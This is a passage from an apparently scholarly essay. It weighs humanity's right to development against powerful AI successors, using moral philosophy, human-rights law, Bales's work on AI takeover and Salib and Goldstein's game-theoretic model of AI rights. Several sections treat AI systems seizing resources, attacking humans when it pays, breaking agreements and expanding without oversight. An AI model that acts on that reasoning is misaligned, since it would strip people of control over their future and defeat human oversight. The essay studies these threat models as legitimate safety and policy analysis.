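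Hume thought that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want. If he is right, a very intelligent machine could understand the argument for humanity's right and still have no desire to respect it, just as a burglar can understand property law and still steal. Whether AI successors respected the right would then depend mostly on what the first powerful systems wanted, and therefore on the people who trained them.

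Kant thought that reason requires moral conduct. One of his tests asks whether everybody could act in the same way. Stealing fails, as Livingston and Risse explain, because there would be no property to steal if everybody stole. Suppose AI successors adopt the rule that the strongest party may fix everyone else's share forever. Everybody could follow this rule, but AI systems would have trouble wanting that, because a stronger system may one day surpass them too. An AI system that expects successors of its own therefore has a reason to keep settlements open to revision.

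Kant's theory gives less support to a demand that AI successors supply humanity with energy than to a demand that they not obstruct it. He believed that people must sometimes help others, but he left them a good deal of freedom to decide when and how much. Similarly, it is easier to establish that richer states have a duty not to obstruct poorer states' development than that they have a duty to pay for it.

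Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one somebody could reasonably reject. The third generation in the reserve could reasonably reject a principle that lets AI systems close the settlement permanently, since a review every fifty years would hardly burden the AI systems. But the AI systems could reasonably reject a principle that obliged them to supply as much energy as anyone asked for. Scanlon's test therefore supports a right to reopen the terms, but not a right to any particular amount of energy.

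Hobbes's argument is the least reassuring for humans. He argued that people accept common rules because they are roughly equal in strength, so that even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or with help from others. AI successors would have no such reason to fear humans. But they might fear one another and set up laws and courts to keep the peace. Humans might benefit from these courts if the AI systems gave them access, just as foreigners can use a country's courts without having helped to create them.

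Kant and Scanlon explain why AI successors ought to respect the right, but nobody can tell in advance whether such arguments would persuade them. Companies and governments already exist and have to obey courts, so their duties are less speculative.

### Developers and states today

Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, but Kriebitz and colleagues note that the principles rely on voluntary compliance. They also find that existing agreements on AI do not identify developers' duties, and that governments have made little progress in working out what the right to development requires of states regarding AI.

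International law binds states more firmly than private parties, partly through the duty to protect. In 2001 the African Commission found that Nigeria had violated several articles of the African Charter in its treatment of the Ogoni people, including by letting oil companies devastate their land. Nigeria's state oil company was part of the venture, but the Commission also held that governments must protect citizens from damaging acts by private parties.

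The first article of both 1966 human rights Covenants is binding law that requires states to promote and respect self-determination. This duty might stop a company from building systems that would end human self-direction. The United States has ratified one Covenant and China the other, so the article binds the two countries where most leading AI companies have their headquarters.

Suppose a government licenses a company to put an AI system irreversibly in charge of the country's power grid, banks and courts. The citizens would lose control of their affairs with their government's permission, and the duty to protect would plausibly forbid the licence. Now suppose ten thousand firms each replace their managers with AI systems because the AI does better work. After thirty years people may have lost just as much control, without any single decision causing the loss. Humans reached the fixed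 reserve in this second way.

Judges have begun to address a similar difficulty in climate cases. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, and found that Switzerland had failed to protect people adequately from climate change. Switzerland produces a tiny fraction of the world's emissions, but the Court did not accept this as an excuse. By analogy, a state could have a duty to limit its own contribution to a worldwide loss of human control. But the judges could rely on decades of climate science and on temperature limits that governments had agreed on. Governments have no comparable agreement on how much delegation to AI is too much.

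Voters might also want an AI system to run the finance ministry, and a people has the right to choose how it is governed. But the next generation has a right to self-determination too, so a choice it cannot reverse is a problem. The most workable version of the duty may therefore be to keep such choices reversible. States could let AI systems do almost any task, provided that people kept the practical ability to take it back. Governments would have to apply this rule early, because people who no longer know how to run a power grid cannot take it back, even if they have the legal right to.

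Some companies and governments have recently made promises consistent with this. The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Anthropic told Axios the same month that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Catherine Thorbecke reported that, according to China's account of a November meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

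The speakers can withdraw such statements, and no court can enforce them. Even if humans do keep control of superintelligent AI, that control could rest with a company's directors or a single government, and most of humanity might have no say. Self-determination belongs to peoples, so a state that owed it to its people could not meet that duty by leaving a few humans in charge.

Today, a court can suspend a licence, order a company to disclose its plans or require a government to regulate the company. After a handover, courts could provide a remedy only if the AI systems accepted their authority. The right would therefore have most of its legal effect before AI successors existed, as a limit on what humans may build and give away.

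### Dependence without conquest

Poorer countries often base their claims on colonial wrongs. Humanity has no such basis for claims against AI successors, which do not exist and have taken nothing. If AI systems one day seized power by force, humans could ask for reparations, but in the story of the fixed reserve, humans handed over their industries themselves.

Any historical grievance might even belong to the AI successors. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. These companies may delete a system, change its goals or keep it at work all day. If some AI systems turned out to have interests that matter morally, they could complain about how humans had treated them.

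Humans could instead argue that AI systems owe them a share because humans created them. Kriebitz and colleagues describe how AI depends on human-made data, including artists' work that companies have used without consent or payment. This gives the artists a good claim against the companies, but it gives humanity a much weaker one against AI successors centuries later. Children owe their existence and language to their parents, but this does not entitle the parents to a share of everything their descendants earn.

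Dependence is a better ground. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1985 that people have special duties towards those who are especially vulnerable to their choices, however the vulnerability came about. A climber who finds an injured stranger on an empty mountain has a duty to help because nobody else can, even though the climber did not cause the accident. Everybody in the reserve depends on one supplier for energy, so on Goodin's view the AI systems would have duties to them even though humans caused their own dependence. Dependence is a strong ground for protection, but it covers growth only if people are also vulnerable to losing control of their future.

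Humans do not automatically lose power when AI systems gain it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power over other people from power to do things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses, but a researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful and makes patients more powerful too. Enormously capable AI systems could likewise make humans more powerful.

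Bales then distinguishes three ways in which humans could still lose power.

| Kind of disempowerment | What it means | Humans in the fixed reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do | At least as a possibility, since the AI systems could interfere whenever they liked |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build good everyday lives | No |
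| Disenfranchisement | Humans lose their influence over how civilisation develops | Almost completely |

One of Bales's examples closely resembles the reserve. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. He counts this as disenfranchisement, because humans have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. He admits that some people would not call it disempowerment, and he leaves open how bad it would be.

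No human has any influence over the galaxy today, but people can still hope that their descendants will have some, and nobody has forbidden it. The people in the reserve have lost that possibility as a group, rather than as individuals, because a single person has almost no influence over civilisation in either case.

How likely this is depends on the goals AI systems have. Bales thinks severe disempowerment is most plausible if some of them have goals with no limit in time or scale, such as making as much money as possible forever. A system that only has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute would gain little from controlling a galaxy's resources.

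AI systems would have the most reason to control humans directly if they were strong enough to do so but still needed human labour or feared human resistance. Bales calls this range of abilities the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it must exist. More capable systems might ignore humans and take the resources. He regards the arguments for the most extreme outcomes as speculative, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Losing self-direction would therefore give humanity a good ground for a claim, but the risk of losing it is a weaker reason for states to act now.

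### AI systems with claims of their own

Human rights belong only to humans, which may look arbitrary in a world with other minds. In *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, Risse finds that these rights rest on an unstated assumption that humans rank above other forms of life. Machines that surpassed humans in intelligence, and perhaps in morality, would call that assumption into question. If humans have rights because of their rank, AI successors could use the same reasoning to put themselves first.

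Humans can base the right to development on having certain abilities, regardless of how they rank in them. Rawls compared the ability to lead a moral life to being inside a circle. Some points are closer to the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside. A brilliant physicist has no more human rights than her neighbours, and the existence of a far more brilliant mind would not reduce their rights. On this view, humans have a claim to direct their future because they can make plans and argue about where their societies should go, and they would keep these abilities however clever their successors became.

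A drawback of this reply is that the protected group would also include AI systems with the same abilities. In *Human Rights, Artificial Intelligence and Heideggerian Technoskepticism*, Risse thinks it quite plausible that some machines will have some kind of moral status, which may or may not be lower than that of humans. AI successors might also define the protected group more narrowly and exclude humans, as humans have excluded animals on factory farms.

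Suppose AI systems also have a right to development, and every mind counts equally. The ten billion people in the reserve have one hundred-thousandth as much energy as the AI economy. If there were a quadrillion AI minds, or a hundred thousand for each human, humans and AIs would have the same amount of energy per mind, so the settlement would be equal even if it looked insulting to humanity.

AI systems could also reach that number by multiplying, which Salib and Goldstein compare to copying and pasting. As Bales notes, it is unclear how to count AI systems, so a thousand copies of one program might be a thousand claimants or only one. If shares depended on numbers, AI systems could shrink humanity's share at will by making more copies.

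Counting each side as one people does not work either. The UN General Assembly treats states this way, giving each one vote whatever its population. If humanity and the AI successors were two equal peoples, each might claim half of everything, but it would be hard to defend giving half to ten billion humans when there were a quadrillion AIs.

Self-determination is easier to share than resources because it does not have to be divided among claimants. Humanity and its AI successors could each govern themselves, and neither could set a permanent limit on the other. They would still need a fair procedure for allocating resources that both wanted.

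The same principle would restrict humans. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, reproduce or keep their activities private, because AI systems that grew quickly in secret could upset the balance of power. If these systems had moral status, humans would be treating them roughly as the AI systems treat humans in the reserve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they consider only human safety and that AI welfare may also matter.

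Human rights law allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate, so danger could justify a temporary limit on AI self-improvement if people reviewed it as they learned more. A permanent limit would be much harder to justify, at least for humans who say that nobody may impose one on them.

Bales allows that in a society humans and AI systems already shared, it might be just for the AI systems to have most of the influence if they had moral status and were far more numerous, but he distinguishes this from the claim that humans should create such a society. An AI system that is never built has no claim to development, so humans can protect their own future by choosing what to build, without taking anything from an existing mind. Once the AI systems exist, humans have to take their interests into account.

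### How much could humanity claim?

A right to keep growing could leave nothing for others. Canadian judges had this concern about a people's right to sell fish, which had no natural limit. The same objection would apply among humans even if AI systems had no moral status, because one group might want an entire star for an experiment while another wanted to live beside it.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people may take unowned land by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Applied to space, this rule would let AI systems take star systems freely while there were plenty left, but they would have to stop before claiming everything that humans could reach. Humans would have to leave room for AI systems too. The rule protects the would-be settlers in the reserve better than the people who want ten times humanity's energy for an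 experiment, because the settlers could use a planet that nobody had claimed.

The rule works best before anyone has claimed much. If AI systems expand much faster than humans, they could claim every useful planet within reach before the first human ship arrived. Leaving enough for humans would then require the AI systems to give up some of what they had claimed. Governments could reduce this problem by deciding now that no one may claim all of a resource that later generations might need.

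A narrower right is also easier to reconcile with other claims. Humanity could claim a guaranteed minimum, freedom to improve its condition within fair rules, and a say in changing those rules. Open-ended development requires that humans be able to dispute how resources are allocated, but not that they win every dispute.

But none of this stops a much stronger party from ignoring the rules. Kenya ignored two judgments that its treaties obliged it to respect, and AI successors could have far less to lose than Kenya. This is a good reason to seek an arrangement in which the stronger party also gains from keeping its word.

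### Peace through trade

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems three sets of private rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. They think these rights would make humans safer. Their argument depends only on whether AI systems respond rationally to incentives, not on whether they are conscious.

They start from a simple model in which humans and AI systems have different goals, and each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI systems'.

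| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave AI systems alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI systems attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. The AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back.

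A promise not to fight would not help. Salib and Goldstein explain that if one side broke it and won, no functioning court would be left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody would be left to bring it. This is a serious problem for any settlement that relies only on a written right to development.

They also doubt that humans could secure peace by promising AI systems a right not to be deleted. Humans would have to give something up every time they respected this right, so the AI systems would expect them to violate it eventually.

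Small contracts are different because a court can enforce each one and both sides gain. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001 from trade, more than it would have gained from a surprise attack. Peace is then in both sides' interest, provided each trusts the other to keep trading.

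Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that the parties value later gains less, and say that including this would generally mean only that more deals were needed. But even an endless series of deals may not be enough. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, the series is worth 3 / (1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. An AI system that valued gains a year away 5 per cent less than immediate ones would need at least 86 deals a year. With fewer, trade would never be worth more than attack, however long it continued. Billions of contracts between humans and AI systems would easily be enough, but a few large bargains between governments might not be.

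Trade also has to remain useful to the AI systems after they become better than humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, an idea from trade economics. Alice, a tax lawyer, earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI system might likewise pay people to maintain its computers if its own time were worth more spent on other work.

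This works only if AI systems run short of something that humans do not need. If they ran short of advanced computer chips, humans would still be useful, because people can live without chips. If they ran short of energy, keeping people alive would use energy the AI systems needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI systems would then have a strong incentive to take all of it. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull a plough, but tractors did it better and the land that grew their feed had other uses. Unlike the horses, humans would at least start with property and weapons.

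The fixed reserve is a share of energy, so its inhabitants would be in the bad case if the AI systems were short of energy. In the story, they survive only because the AI systems are not hostile to them.

### Survival or development?

Trade with AI systems could bring humans far more than survival. Salib and Goldstein expect these systems to offer scientific discoveries that make people healthier and richer, and they think extreme prosperity is possible but not guaranteed. By the standard of constant improvement, a few centuries of such trade might be the best period in human history.

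The fear of war could also improve humanity's terms. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side had an even chance of winning. Each side would end up with 40 per cent on average, so each would prefer any peaceful division that gave it more. The same reasoning gives a limit on what humans could secure through fear alone as AI systems grew stronger. If the AI systems' chance of winning is *p* and war destroys a share *w* of everything, they would accept peace only if they kept at least *p*(1 − *w*), which would leave humans with at most 1 − *p*(1 − *w*).

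| AI systems' chance of winning | Share of resources destroyed | Most that humans could secure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 6% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

In the last row, humans get a hundred-thousandth of everything, about the same proportion as the fixed reserve. An agreement based on fear would therefore leave humans a smaller share as the AI systems became more powerful, unless the two sides had fixed the terms earlier and the AI systems still had a reason to keep them.

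Salib and Goldstein recognize that trade and fear are weak restraints on very powerful AI, so they would attach duties to the new rights. The law could forbid AI systems from making themselves more capable without human oversight, or from getting better at the jobs humans still do best. Humans could also build a system that would wreck advanced chip production if AI systems attacked. These measures might keep humans useful and dangerous enough to matter for longer. They would also reduce the benefits of AI, since a system barred from learning a job cannot do it more cheaply.

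Salib and Goldstein's proposal creates a further problem for the right to development. AI systems that are allowed to own property and make contracts could gradually acquire almost everything without conquest, as in the story of the fixed reserve. One town might sell its power station for a cure for dementia, and the next might sell its mine for something just as valuable. Both sides would gain from every sale, but after a century humans might have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone protects humans only until the resources have changed hands, and that human labour must be worth something for the protection to continue.

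This outcome is permissible under contract law because every seller agreed, but it conflicts with the right to development, under which a people's sovereignty over its resources is inalienable. Governments could use this principle to limit contracts with AI systems. A town could lease its power station for thirty years but not sell it, and no council could sign away humanity's access to space. Leases would bring in less money than sales, but the next generation could negotiate again, perhaps for a better price, and the AI systems would still have a reason to deal with that generation.

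A lease protects humans only if they can get the property back when it ends. Very powerful AI systems could refuse to return it, just as they could break any other agreement. But while they still depended on human courts and suppliers, humans could insist on leases without having to persuade the AI systems that humanity has a right to development.
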